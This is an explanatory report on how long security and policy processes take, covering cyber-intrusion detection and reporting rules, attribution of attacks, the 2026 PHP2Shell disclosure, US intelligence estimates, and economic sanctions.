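Detection is getting slower even as breakout times fall, partly because the figures largely describe different attackers. Criminals who want a ransom move quickly and then announce themselves, whereas spies want to stay in the network. Kutscher describes groups that hide in routers and other devices at the edge of a network, which usually can't run standard security software. These groups use the network's own functions instead of bringing in tools that might set off an alarm.

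Kutscher thinks the longer median probably reflects attackers' growing skill at evading defences. The median could also rise if Mandiant investigated a larger share of espionage cases, even if no defender had become slower. There is some evidence that defenders are improving. Organisations first detected the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43%, and learned of it from someone outside in the rest.

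A long dwell time also slows the steps that follow. Intruders using a program called BRICKSTORM have stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, but many organisations keep their activity logs for only 90. An organisation that detects an intruder after that long has lost the records of roughly the first 310 days, including those showing how the intruder got in. Responders then can't be sure they have closed the original entry point.

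### Reporting deadlines

Three sets of rules show how quickly victims are legally expected to report incidents. The first is NIS2, a European Union directive that covers sectors such as energy, transport and health. The second comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. The third covers US critical infrastructure and follows from a law called CIRCIA.

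| Rule | When the clock starts | Deadline | Who gets the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (2022) | The organisation becomes aware of a significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notification in 72 hours, final report a month after that notification | National authority or response team |
| SEC rule (2023) | The company decides that the incident is material, meaning important to investors | Four business days | The public |
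| CIRCIA (law passed in 2022, rule not yet final in November 2026) | The organisation reasonably believes that a substantial incident has happened | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency |

The SEC's four-day deadline starts only once a company has judged an incident to be material, which it must do "without unreasonable delay". If that judgement reasonably takes three weeks, investors may wait nearly four weeks and the company will still have met the deadline. The US attorney general can also allow a delay if publication would endanger national security or public safety.

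CIRCIA will give companies three days to report a cyber incident, but its deadlines do not yet bind anyone because the detailed rule is still unfinished after more than four and a half years. CISA missed the legal deadline for writing the rule and then expected to finish by September 2026 (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). It sent the final text to the White House on 1 October (Paubox, *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House*, 2026), and the text was still awaiting review on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

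NIS2 requires a partial report first because different facts become available at different times. After 24 hours, a victim can usually say that something serious has happened and whether it looks malicious or might affect other countries. After 72 hours, it can give a first assessment of the damage and share any technical traces of the intruder. The root cause may take weeks to establish. If victims reported only once, authorities would either get guesses about the cause or hear about the incident too late to help anyone else.

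Other possible victims can act on very little information, without knowing the attacker's name or the full extent of the damage. The Indonesian bank's chief information officer described having staff search the logs for similar intrusions after learning that another bank had been hit. The Australian bank's head of threat intelligence said that new techniques tend to appear in North America and Europe first, which gives Australian banks some warning.

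None of these deadlines covers dwell time, the period before an intrusion is detected. If a spy stays hidden for 122 days and the victim warns the authorities within 24 hours of detection, the authorities learn of the intrusion on about day 123.

### Naming the attacker

Victims can contain an attack without knowing who is behind it, but governments need attribution to accuse or punish another state. The table shows the number of days to a formal public accusation in three well-known cases.

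| Attack | Clock starts | Formal accusation | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, whose files the attackers stole and destroyed | 24 November 2014, when staff found their computers disabled | 19 December 2014, FBI names North Korea | 25 |
| Viasat, whose satellite modems stopped working in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | 24 February 2022, the day of the attack | 10 May 2022, the EU, the US, the UK and others name Russia | 75 |
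| SolarWinds, whose software updates the attackers used to enter customers' networks | 13 December 2020, when the company disclosed the breach | 15 April 2021, the White House names Russia's foreign intelligence service | 123 |

The SolarWinds figure would be much higher if it were measured from the attack. Customers began receiving the infected updates in March 2020, about nine months before the disclosure.

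Before making a formal accusation, a government must be confident enough in the evidence and make a political decision to speak. Outsiders can't see exactly when an intelligence agency becomes confident, but early statements give some indication. In the SolarWinds case, US agencies said on 5 January, after 23 days, that the attackers were "likely Russian in origin". Four weeks after the Viasat attack, unnamed US officials told The Washington Post that Russian military intelligence was responsible. In the Sony Pictures case, the FBI accused North Korea after 25 days. Some official view had emerged within about four weeks in all three cases, and most of the difference in how long the formal accusations took arose after that.

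Investigators may have spent some of that later time strengthening the evidence. In April 2021 the White House expressed "high confidence" in its attribution of SolarWinds, a stronger claim than the earlier "likely". But governments also have to decide how much evidence they can publish without exposing their sources, agree on a statement with allies and prepare any sanctions. In this case, a new US administration had taken office in January.

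Political leaders can also name a suspect before their agencies do. Five days after the SolarWinds disclosure, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said the attackers were "pretty clearly" Russian. The next day, President Trump suggested China might have been responsible.

A quick accusation can be harder to defend. When the FBI blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, it withheld part of its evidence to protect its sources, and several independent security researchers said they were unconvinced. Prosecutors published a much more detailed case in September 2018, when they charged a North Korean programmer almost four years after the attack.

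Attributing a cyberattack generally takes months or years, and public anger may have faded by then, according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025). AI could speed up attribution by comparing clues from many more sources. It could also remove some clues. An attack script reveals less about its author if Russian and Chinese groups both use the same model to write it, and attackers could tell a model to imitate another group's style. Other clues would remain, such as the attacker's motive, the ownership of the servers and the commanders' communications.

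Even with much faster analysis, accusations might not come much sooner. If AI had cut the first 23 days of the SolarWinds investigation to three, the formal accusation would still have come after 103 days, unless AI had also sped up the later steps.

### Why operations stay slow

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, makes a similar argument about cyber operations in general. Individual actions such as scanning a network are already so fast that AI can do little to speed them up, and attackers may have to slow them down to avoid detection. AI can help more with slow technical work, such as finding flaws and writing fixes. But whole operations take much longer than their technical steps because people and bureaucracies have to weigh the consequences. Lohn expects this to continue as long as people want to control the agents that work for them.

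Delegating everything to machines might not remove the delay. The people with a stake in an operation often want different things and haven't said so, and even a very capable system would have to find out what they want. The head of a bank's payments business, for example, may not consider how many hours of outage would be acceptable until someone asks.

Lohn calls these assessments preliminary, and they are based on reasoning rather than measurements. They may also need qualifying, since the human operators of the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 kept control of the main decisions without slowing the campaign much, presumably because they had few people to consult. The pace may therefore depend more on how many people must agree than on whether a human decides at all, which would favour small groups of attackers over large institutions.

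Lohn also argues that the pace depends largely on how willing an organisation is to delegate. Fear that a rival will gain an advantage by handing decisions to AI may do more to spread the practice than improvements in the technology. If that is right, a government could give up control before it has good evidence that the system decides well. It could even do so because it wrongly believes a rival has done the same, since outsiders can rarely see who or what makes the decisions in a foreign cyber agency.

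### The PHP flaws of 2026

Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs most of the world's websites, show that technical work can be fast while a decision is slow. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes their early history.

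| Date | Days after the report | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | A developer finds the first signs of one flaw |
| 30 July 2026 | −12 | The security company Calif begins an AI-assisted audit |
| 11 August | 0 | Calif and OpenAI separately report that attackers could exploit it |
| 17 October | 67 | Amazon records an attempted attack |
| 20 October | 70 | The flaws' identification numbers leak |
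| 21 October | 71 | PHP releases the fix, a day early |
| 30 October | 80 | Destructive attacks begin |

In 2024 nobody knew a practical way to exploit the problem, and every proposed fix would either have broken existing websites or required changes to many third-party add-ons. PHP's security team worked by consensus and feared choosing the wrong fix, so work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls this a "structural failure" and also blames a lack of staff.

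The new audit produced a working attack within 12 days, and the fix then became the top priority. The team has since begun moving to majority decisions, which should prevent similar deadlocks. It had reason to be cautious earlier, because a faulty fix to PHP could break websites around the world, much as CrowdStrike's update crashed computers in 2024.

The companies involved had agreed to keep the flaws secret until 22 October. After the leak, PHP brought the release forward by only a day because the fix was still being packaged (Greig, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, 2026). Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack working. On the morning of 21 October, the software distributor Chainguard released the fix more than six hours before everyone else (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop*, 2026). Attackers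 could study Chainguard's version to find the flaw while most users had no way to repair it.

Meanwhile, website operators had to rely on rumours. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) reports that the rumours were right about the severity but wrong about most of the details, and didn't mention the temporary measure that would have helped. More than 30 British government services went offline as a precaution, along with government sites in several other European countries.

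The secrecy may have failed even before the leak. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon saw an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the fix. Widespread attempts began soon after the release, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026), but success took longer. On 27 October, Jones's *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (2026) reported the first confirmed case, on decoy servers that researchers had set up to attract attackers.

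By December, people in the industry were debating whether they had overreacted (Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*). The shutdowns were probably reasonable, because operators could reverse them within hours or days and nobody knew at the time how soon attackers would succeed. PHP2Shell did lead to real damage from 30 October, when attackers combined it with another flaw to break into unpatched Check Point network gateways and used data-erasing malware against some Israeli organisations. A second wave from 2 November hit organisations around the world, without that malware (Jones (2026), in *PHP2Shell flaw exploited in chained attacks targeting unpatched Check Point gateways*).

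The first of these attacks came nine days after the fix, while organisations typically take 43 days to patch a flaw fully. Many servers may never get the fix, because PHP no longer supports versions older than 8.2. Greig cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about half of the vulnerable systems may remain unpatched.

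## Intelligence estimates

Besides attributing past events, governments need to know what other states are hiding or likely to do next. The most formal US assessment of such questions is a National Intelligence Estimate, which presents the joint judgement of the country's intelligence agencies. An estimate usually takes months to produce, though officials once finished one in a single evening. It belongs to the assessment stage of a decision cycle, so someone else still has to choose a response.

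### Warnings, briefs and estimates

An intelligence estimate weighs all the evidence the agencies hold on one large question, such as how close a country is to having a nuclear weapon. By contrast, a missile warning reports that something is happening and has to arrive within minutes, and the President's Daily Brief covers the latest developments in short items each morning.

More people also check an estimate than check other intelligence papers. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) explains that agencies write many of those papers without consulting one another, and that the managers who approve them often haven't read the underlying reports. One analyst's view can therefore reach the president before anyone else with the same expertise has looked at it.

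### How the agencies make one

Senior officials, members of Congress and military commanders can request an estimate. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts, then manages the work. One of its officers writes the terms of reference, which set out the key questions, drafting assignments and schedule, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*.

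Agreeing on the questions for an estimate can take a while. UPI (2006) described discussions in August 2006 about the scope of an estimate Congress wanted on Iraq's stability. Paul Pillar, a former national intelligence officer, said the terms should cover everything in such a request "unless you have a damn good reason to leave something out". Congress received the estimate in January 2007.

One or more analysts write a draft, and experts at each agency comment on it. Representatives of the agencies then meet to settle the text, a step called coordination. The CIA's clandestine service checks whether the human sources are reliable, and outside experts usually read the result. Finally, the heads of the agencies meet and typically approve the estimate the same day.

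The estimate formally belongs to the director who heads the intelligence agencies, whom the other agency heads cannot outvote. An agency that cannot persuade the others may record its dissent in a footnote. Footnotes probably also save time, because the agencies can finish without agreeing on everything. PHP's security team had no comparable way to proceed without agreement when it stalled over a fix.

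Guidelines from 1994 allow two to three weeks for a fast estimate, four to eight weeks for a normal one and two months or more for a long one. But the council's vice chairman told the Senate committee that 60 days would be very fast and that three to six months was typical.

These official figures cover the whole process, but the dates of the three estimates in the table show how long some of the steps took. The 1956 estimate considered how far the Soviet Union would go after it threatened Britain and France over their attack on Egypt. The dates for the slowest estimate come partly from an account of its preparation on OODA Loop, a security website.

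| Step | Soviet intentions over Suez, 1956 | Iraq's weapons, 2002 | Terrorist threats to the US, 2006–07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of reference and drafting | 30 minutes, with no terms of reference | 11 days | About seven months |
| Coordination meetings | None before the approval meeting | One day | Several days |
| Review by outside experts | None | None | Yes |
| Whole process | One evening | 19 days | About nine months |

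A declassified CIA paper says that when only hours are available, the procedure shrinks to its two essential steps, drafting and approval. In the slowest case, most of the time passed before the agencies met to coordinate the draft.

### Cuba, 1962

On 19 September 1962, the agencies approved a special estimate, a type used for urgent questions, on the Soviet arms build-up in Cuba. They thought the Soviet Union would gain militarily from putting medium-range nuclear missiles there but probably wouldn't do it, because the move would break with past Soviet practice. The first missiles had already arrived, and a US spy plane photographed them on 14 October, 25 days after the estimate.

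Taking longer over the estimate would have helped only if analysts had waited for those photographs. US planes had not flown over the western interior of Cuba for more than a month, partly because officials feared losing one to new anti-aircraft missiles. Refugees had reported seeing large missiles, but many such reports had been wrong before. John McCone, the director of the CIA, suspected nuclear missiles because he reasoned that the anti-aircraft missiles must be there to protect something valuable. He cabled his doubts from his honeymoon in France, but the estimate went out unchanged. The decisive mistake was to assume that Soviet leaders would avoid a risk that looked foolish to officials in Washington.

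President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October. On 19 and 20 October, the agencies finished special estimates of how the Soviet Union might respond to a blockade, an air strike or an invasion. The accuracy of these estimates is hard to judge because Kennedy never ordered the air strike or the invasion. The agencies had much better evidence than in September, but it still had large gaps. They estimated that there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, when there were more than 40,000, and did not know that those troops had short-range nuclear weapons.

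### Iraq, 2002

In September 2002, as Congress prepared to debate a war with Iraq, several senators asked for an intelligence estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Work had begun by the morning of 12 September. The drafters took much of the text from earlier papers, sent out a draft on 23 September and met analysts from the intelligence agencies two days later. The agency heads approved the estimate on 1 October. It stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, investigators found no active programmes. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that most of the major judgements overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it.

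The committee asked the analysts what the rush had cost. Their answers appear in a chapter called *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*:

- An analyst at the Department of Energy said that "lots of good scientific debate did not occur".
- CIA analysts regretted the flat statement that Baghdad "has" chemical and biological weapons. The body of the estimate was more cautious, but a State Department analyst pointed out that many people read only the key judgements at the front.
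- Another State Department analyst disagreed with the claim that Iraq was developing a drone probably meant to deliver biological weapons. The Air Force had dissented in a footnote, and the analyst blamed the speed of the process for not having joined it.

Many of the analysts nevertheless said their main conclusions would have been the same with more time. The committee agreed, finding that more time might have corrected minor inaccuracies but that haste had not caused any of the fundamental flaws. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2011), however, says the case suggests that shortening the schedule can be counterproductive.

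Haste probably explains much of the overconfident wording, which mattered because legislators were about to vote. It explains the central error less well, because the agencies had been making similar judgements for years. An outside review might not have challenged those judgements. The council's vice chairman said that outside experts would have been "an amen chorus". According to the Los Angeles Times' *What other inquiries found* (2005), the committee also blamed groupthink, which had left CIA analysts unable to consider that Iraq might have dismantled its weapons.

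The role of political pressure is also disputed. Prados (2008), in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, argues that the agencies had given in to the White House before anyone requested the estimate, and cites a July 2002 draft of the paper that later presented the case to the public. James Clapper, who ran one of the agencies at the time, told the Senate in 2010 that the cause was "ineptitude" rather than pressure. Either pressure or ineptitude could produce a wrong estimate, however long the agencies had to write it.

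An estimate begun on 12 September and taking the typical three to six months would have been finished between December and March, after Congress voted on 10 and 11 October. It could have used what UN inspectors found after they returned to Iraq in November, but not in time for the vote. To have more time before the vote, the agencies needed to start earlier, and the committee criticised them for waiting until senators asked. If they had begun on 1 July, they would have had the three months that intelligence officers said they would ideally want.

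### Ukraine, 2021–22

The warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine came from months of continuous assessment rather than a single estimate. By the end of October 2021, US agencies had told President Biden that Russia was planning a major attack. CIA director William Burns went to Moscow in early November to warn against it. On 3 December, US officials told the press that Russia could invade early in 2022 with up to 175,000 troops. On 18 February, Biden said that President Putin had decided to invade. The invasion began on 24 February, 83 days after the December warning.

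Western governments were able to announce large sanctions that same day because they had spent the winter preparing for this possibility. By February, leaders needed to know only what had changed since the last report. An air force relies on similar preparation to strike a mobile launcher within minutes, but the governments' preparation took months.

Despite the long lead time, the allies did not agree. French and German officials saw much of the American intelligence but still doubted that Russia would launch a full invasion. France's top general later said that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would be too damaging for Russia. This resembles the mistake of September 1962, when analysts also expected a rival to avoid a move that they themselves considered unwise. The US agencies were right about the invasion but wrong about how it would go, as many officials expected Kyiv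 to fall within days.

### Is coordination worth the delay?

John McLaughlin, who once ran the estimate process as the CIA's deputy director, told the commission on the September 2001 attacks that estimates take a lot of time, that negotiation waters down their judgements and that they may repeat what is already in other papers. A 2004 review by former senior intelligence officials, also quoted by the Congressional Research Service, found that preparing an estimate mainly meant compiling old judgements and debating disagreements.

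Other officials told the commission that this debate was the point, because it shows what the agencies know, what they don't know and where they differ. A declassified CIA text lists every agency's participation, from first concept to final draft, among the main safeguards of an estimate's integrity. *Breaking the ONE* (2022) traces an earlier dispute over how to produce estimates, from 1960 to 1973, when the CIA's director abolished the office responsible for them.

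Coordination helps more when the agencies think independently. Suppose three agencies review a draft and each has a 50% chance of noticing a particular error. All three will miss it one time in eight if they work independently, but they may all miss it half the time if they share the same assumptions. In 2002 nearly everyone believed that Iraq still had banned weapons, so adding reviewers who shared that belief would have achieved little.

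Coordination worked better on one question. Most agencies thought Iraq had bought certain aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but the Department of Energy, which had enrichment experts, disagreed, and the estimate included its dissent. The process therefore recorded the better answer, though it did not correct the majority. Many readers stop at the key judgements, so an important dissent probably belongs there too.

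US agencies must now submit formal assessments of the sources behind an estimate's critical judgements, and estimates explain what phrases such as "we judge" mean. These steps take extra time, but they address known causes of the 2002 errors more directly than a longer deadline would.

### What AI could shorten

In 2026, the CIA used AI to write an intelligence report without human involvement for the first time, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects to have AI "co-workers" in all of the agency's analysis software within two years. He said they would help to draft key judgements, edit text and compare drafts with the agency's analytical standards, but would not "do the thinking for our analysts" (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). The CIA also tested 300 AI projects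 in a year, some of them for data processing and translation (The Decoder, *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*). The agency's director, John Ratcliffe, says that it cannot wait for a risk-free approach (DiMolfetta, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, 2026).

These tools mostly speed up the work that comes before the agencies meet. If AI had cut the drafting of the Iraq estimate from 11 days to one, the whole process would have taken nine days instead of 19. Faster drafting would have made little difference in 1956, when one person wrote the draft in half an hour and the agency heads spent most of the evening discussing it.

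Some contributors to the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, want to go further. Schlickenmaier, in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, warns that the agencies could become obsolete unless they change how they work. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025) proposes collecting, analysing and sharing intelligence at the same time instead of one after another. This would suit a situation like the build-up around Ukraine, where the evidence changed daily. It fits a formal estimate less well, because the agencies' heads have to approve a fixed text.

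*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the same journal, argues that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because the assessments sound authoritative, and that the models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. A model that drafts from old reports could also repeat their assumptions, as the human drafters did in 2002. If every agency used the same model, their reviews would be less independent, which would weaken coordination even if the meetings continued.

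Checking a draft against the agency's standards seems a safer use of AI. In 2002, software could have flagged that the key judgements were stated with more certainty than the text supporting them. Faster drafting could also leave more time for people to check the result. If AI had saved ten days on the Iraq estimate, the council could have spent them on the outside review it skipped and still finished by 1 October.

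## Sanctions: from decision to effect

When a government finds another state's conduct unacceptable, it often responds with economic sanctions, which restrict trade, finance or travel. It can adopt them within days, sometimes hours. The other state may take years to change its conduct, and often never does.

### Four clocks

The United Nations imposed sanctions on Iraq four days after it invaded Kuwait in 1990, but Iraq did not leave until a war drove it out. A single figure for how long sanctions take is therefore of little use unless readers know which of four periods it covers.

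| Clock | Runs from | Runs to | Rough duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | The event | The people with authority agree to act | Hours to years |
| Legal force | Their agreement | The rule binds banks and firms | Hours to days, or months for a phased ban |
| Compliance | The rule binding them | Banks and firms stop the forbidden business | Hours for a bank freezing an account, months or years for trade |
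| Effect | The business stopping | The target changes its conduct | Months to decades, or never |

If nobody knows who was responsible, the time taken to decide on sanctions includes the time taken to find out. This is one reason the EU took three years to impose sanctions over the NotPetya malware attack.

The time between decision and effect matters most for financial sanctions, because an owner who expects a freeze can empty an account in minutes. Western governments announced restrictions on Russia's central bank on Saturday, 26 February 2022, and had them in force by Monday. Trade bans can take effect more slowly. The EU's ban on seaborne Russian crude oil became law on 3 June 2022 but did not apply until 5 December, which gave refineries six months to find other suppliers.

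### The United States: one signature

A US president can impose sanctions without a vote in Congress. Under a 1977 law, the president declares a national emergency over a foreign threat and signs an executive order that describes who may be sanctioned and how. The Treasury's sanctions office then publishes a list of names, after its staff and lawyers have assembled evidence on each one. American banks must freeze the listed parties' property as soon as the listing takes effect. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president signs an extension.

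Once a sanctions order exists, the Treasury can add names under it without a new order. President Biden signed a broad order on Russia on 15 April 2021, the day the White House blamed Russia for the SolarWinds hack. Ten months later, on 22 February 2022, the Treasury used that order to sanction two large Russian state banks, one day after Russia recognised two breakaway regions of Ukraine as independent.

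Even sanctions imposed this way do not always take effect at once. Two days later, the Treasury restricted Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, but gave other banks 30 days to close the accounts they held for it.

### The European Union: 27 governments

An EU decision on sanctions needs the agreement of all 27 member governments. The EU's foreign policy chief and the European Commission propose measures, diplomats from each country negotiate the text, and ambassadors settle any remaining disagreements. Ministers then adopt the decision, along with regulations that bind companies directly. The last steps can be quick. EU ambassadors agreed on the 21st package of sanctions against Russia on the morning of 23 July 2026, according to Politis, and the EU had formally adopted it by the next day.

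Most of the delay comes earlier, when a government objects. Suppose each of the 27 has a 95% chance of accepting a proposal as it stands, and that they decide independently. The chance that all of them accept is

0.95²⁷ ≈ 25%

EU sanctions need the agreement of all 27 member governments. If each government independently had a 95% chance of agreeing, a proposal would have about a 25% chance of passing, compared with 95% for a single decision-maker. Real objections are not independent, and a few governments raise most of them, but one objection is enough to block a proposal. The European Commission proposed the ban on Russian oil on 4 May 2022, and the EU adopted it 30 days later, after Hungary had won an exemption for pipeline oil.

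The first packages on Russia came much faster than later ones.

| Packages | Dates | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 2nd | 23 to 25 February 2022 | 2 |
| 11th to 12th | 23 June to 18 December 2023 | 178 |
| 15th to 16th | 16 December 2024 to 24 February 2025 | 70 |
| 16th to 17th | 24 February to 20 May 2025 | 85 |
| 19th to 20th | 23 October 2025 to 23 April 2026 | 182 |
| 20th to 21st | 23 April to 23 July 2026 | 91 |
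| 21st to 22nd | 23 July to 12 October 2026 | 81 |

Defence24 attributes the 182-day gap mainly to Slovak and Hungarian opposition, which ended after repairs to a pipeline that carries Russian oil. The gap was only four days longer than the one in 2023, although Defence24 calls it by far the longest.

These gaps do not measure how long the decisions took. The first package responded to Russia's recognition of the breakaway regions two days earlier, while many later ones extended existing policy and had no obvious starting point. The packages also varied greatly in size. The 22nd added about 1,600 people and organisations, the most yet, according to Meduza's *EU approves largest expansion of sanctions list against Russia* (2026), but the gap before it was shorter than the gap before the 20th. Timing seems to depend less on the length of the list than on whether any member objects.

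The EU could act within two days in 2022 partly because governments had spent the winter preparing, and partly because it already had sanctions laws in place. Political Capital (2022) counts 2,754 sanctions on Russia before 22 February, most of them responses to the annexation of Crimea in 2014 and its aftermath. The EU could amend its 2014 regulations instead of writing new ones, and it still does so. Global Sanctions' *EU adopts 21st Russia sanctions package* (2026) lists amendments to two of the 2014 regulations among the July package's legal acts.

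Unanimity also makes EU sanctions harder to keep. The measures on Russia have generally been set to expire after six months unless every member agrees to renew them, so a dissatisfied government can bargain over them twice a year. In December 2025 the EU removed Russia's frozen central-bank reserves from this cycle by using an emergency economic clause that does not require unanimity.

### The Security Council: nine votes and no veto

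UN sanctions bind every member state, but they need nine votes in the 15-member Security Council and no veto from the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States). One country drafts a text, usually negotiates it with the other permanent members first, and puts it to a vote. Most governments must then write the measures into national law before their companies have to comply.

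The crisis over Kuwait allows a comparison of the three routes, because all of them started with the same event on 2 August 1990.

| Route | Who had to agree | Legal act | Days after the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | The president | 2 August | 0 |
| UN resolution | Nine Council members, with no veto | 6 August | 4 |
| European Community regulation | 12 governments | 8 August | 6 |

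The European governments had agreed on an oil embargo and an asset freeze by 4 August, two days before the UN vote, but their regulation came two days after the vote. Here, larger groups took longer to act, but only slightly longer, because almost everyone wanted the same thing. The Soviet Union, which had often opposed the United States in the Council, joined it in condemning the invasion. Such agreement had been rare. Pape's *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* counts only two uses of mandatory UN sanctions between 1945 and 1990, compared with eight from 1991 to 1994.

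The UN Security Council sanctioned North Korea on 14 October 2006, five days after the country's first nuclear test. Diplomats had some warning, because North Korea had announced the test on 3 October, and they could build on a July resolution about its missiles. After later tests, the Council took 18 days in 2009, 23 in 2013, 56 and then 82 in 2016, and eight in September 2017. The voting rules were the same each time, so the number of parties cannot explain the differences, but the extent of disagreement over the measures varied, particularly between China and the United States. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed new sanctions on North Korea.

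An average of these times would leave out sanctions that were vetoed and sanctions that nobody proposed because a veto was certain. The UN has never sanctioned Russia over Ukraine, for example.

### Snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used the veto to make sanctions easier to restore. The UN Security Council lifted its earlier sanctions in Resolution 2231, which included a procedure known as snapback. If any country still in the deal notified the Council that Iran was seriously violating it, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution.

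France, Germany and Britain, together called the E3, used the procedure in 2025.

| Date | Day | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August | 0 | The E3 notify the Council |
| 19 September | 22 | A resolution to continue the relief gets only four votes |
| 27 September | 30 | Six earlier UN resolutions return to force |
| 29 September | 32 | The EU reimposes its own sanctions |

The E3 had offered to postpone the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its obligations to nuclear inspectors and dealt with its stock of highly enriched uranium. They said Iran "did not engage seriously" with the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Iran's foreign minister said Iran had made good proposals of its own.

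The 30 days cover only the procedure. The German Federal Foreign Office says Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019, so the E3 waited about six years before starting the procedure. They probably acted in August because it was due to expire on 18 October. Pinsent Masons explains that restoring sanctions after that date would have required the agreement of all the permanent members, including Russia and China. Since the procedure takes 30 days, starting it after mid-September would have been risky.

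Snapback shows that the default matters as much as the number of parties. A veto preserves whatever will happen if the Council does nothing. The 1990 sanctions on Iraq had no end date, so any permanent member could keep them in place by vetoing their removal, and the general trade ban lasted almost 13 years. EU sanctions have the opposite default, because they end unless the members agree to renew them.

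The negotiators of 2015 had in effect made the decision ten years early, leaving it only to be triggered, which resembles pre-delegation in nuclear planning. This saved time, but Russia and China joined Iran in denouncing the E3's move as an abuse of the Council's authority.

### From law to compliance

A bank can screen its customers against a new sanctions list within hours, but finding everyone the sanctions cover takes longer. US sanctions, for instance, also apply to companies at least half owned by listed people, even if the companies themselves are not listed, so a bank may have to trace ownership through several countries. Enforcement is slower still. In 2014, the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay $8.9 billion for breaking US sanctions, and it had processed some of the illegal payments ten years earlier.

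Trade figures give a rough measure of compliance. *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the sanctions of 2022 and 2023 cut Russia's trade with the countries that imposed them by about 24%, relative to its trade with other countries. The reduction was largest for the United States and Canada and smallest for Britain and Japan. Within the EU, it was much larger for Sweden, Poland and the Czech Republic than for Malta, Estonia and Latvia. All EU members have the same sanctions law, so much of this variation is probably due to differences in what they trade and how strictly they enforce the law.

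Meanwhile, China and India's share of Russia's crude oil exports rose from 26% in 2021 to about 75% in the first quarter of 2023, according to research cited in *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024). Yalcin and colleagues find that Russia's trade with China, India and Turkey grew by more than ordinary trade diversion would explain, which suggests that trading with those countries had become cheaper or easier. They think the gains might outweigh Russia's losses, but they urge caution about the estimates.

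Felbermayr and colleagues note that a sanctioned economy adapts better as time passes, so the target benefits when a loophole stays open for a long time before a new package closes it. The EU's 20th package, adopted after the 182-day gap, included measures against evasion through other countries.

### How long sanctions last

*Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes TIES, a dataset of 1,412 cases in which a state threatened or imposed sanctions. The cases with a known end lasted 2.43 years on average, but about half ended within a year and 5% lasted almost nine years or more. The average in an older dataset by Gary Hufbauer and colleagues is 6.4 years. Much of the difference comes from which cases each dataset includes. Hufbauer's team concentrated on prominent cases, which often become prominent because they last a long time. TIES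 also includes threats that states never carried out, and nearly half its cases are trade disputes.

Some of the shorter durations behind the TIES figure also reflect a coding rule rather than anything the two governments did. If a government threatens sanctions and never mentions them again, the coders end the case one year after the last news report.

The Global Sanctions Data Base covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. Among sanctions that have ended, those imposed in the 1950s lasted more than 13 years on average, and those imposed in the 2010s lasted 2.7 years. These averages can't show whether sanctions imposed today will end sooner than those of the 1950s, because the 2010s average leaves out the long sanctions that are still in force. A sanction imposed in 2015, for example, is included only if it ended by 2023, after at most about eight years.

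None of these averages measures how long sanctions take to work, because a case can end when the target gives in, the sender gives up or the two sides settle.

### The dispute over success

Hufbauer and colleagues concluded that sanctions had succeeded in 40 of 115 cases between 1914 and 1990. The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 and accepted only five. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*, he found that the direct or indirect use of force had settled 18, that the target had never made the demanded concessions in eight, and that six were only trade disputes.

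The two sides disagree mainly about causation. Hufbauer's team gave each case one score for the result and another for how much sanctions had contributed, then multiplied them. A partly achieved goal could therefore count as a success even if sanctions had only contributed to it. Pape wanted to know whether sanctions could replace military force, so he did not count a case that ended in force as a success. His standard suits a government choosing between sanctions and war, but it is too strict for one that might use both.

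The choice of denominator matters too, as the TIES figures show.

| What counts as success | Successes | Share of all 1,412 cases | Share of 1,024 cases with a recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target gives in, fully or partly | 384 | 27% | 37.5% |
| The same, plus negotiated settlements | 576 | 41% | 56% |

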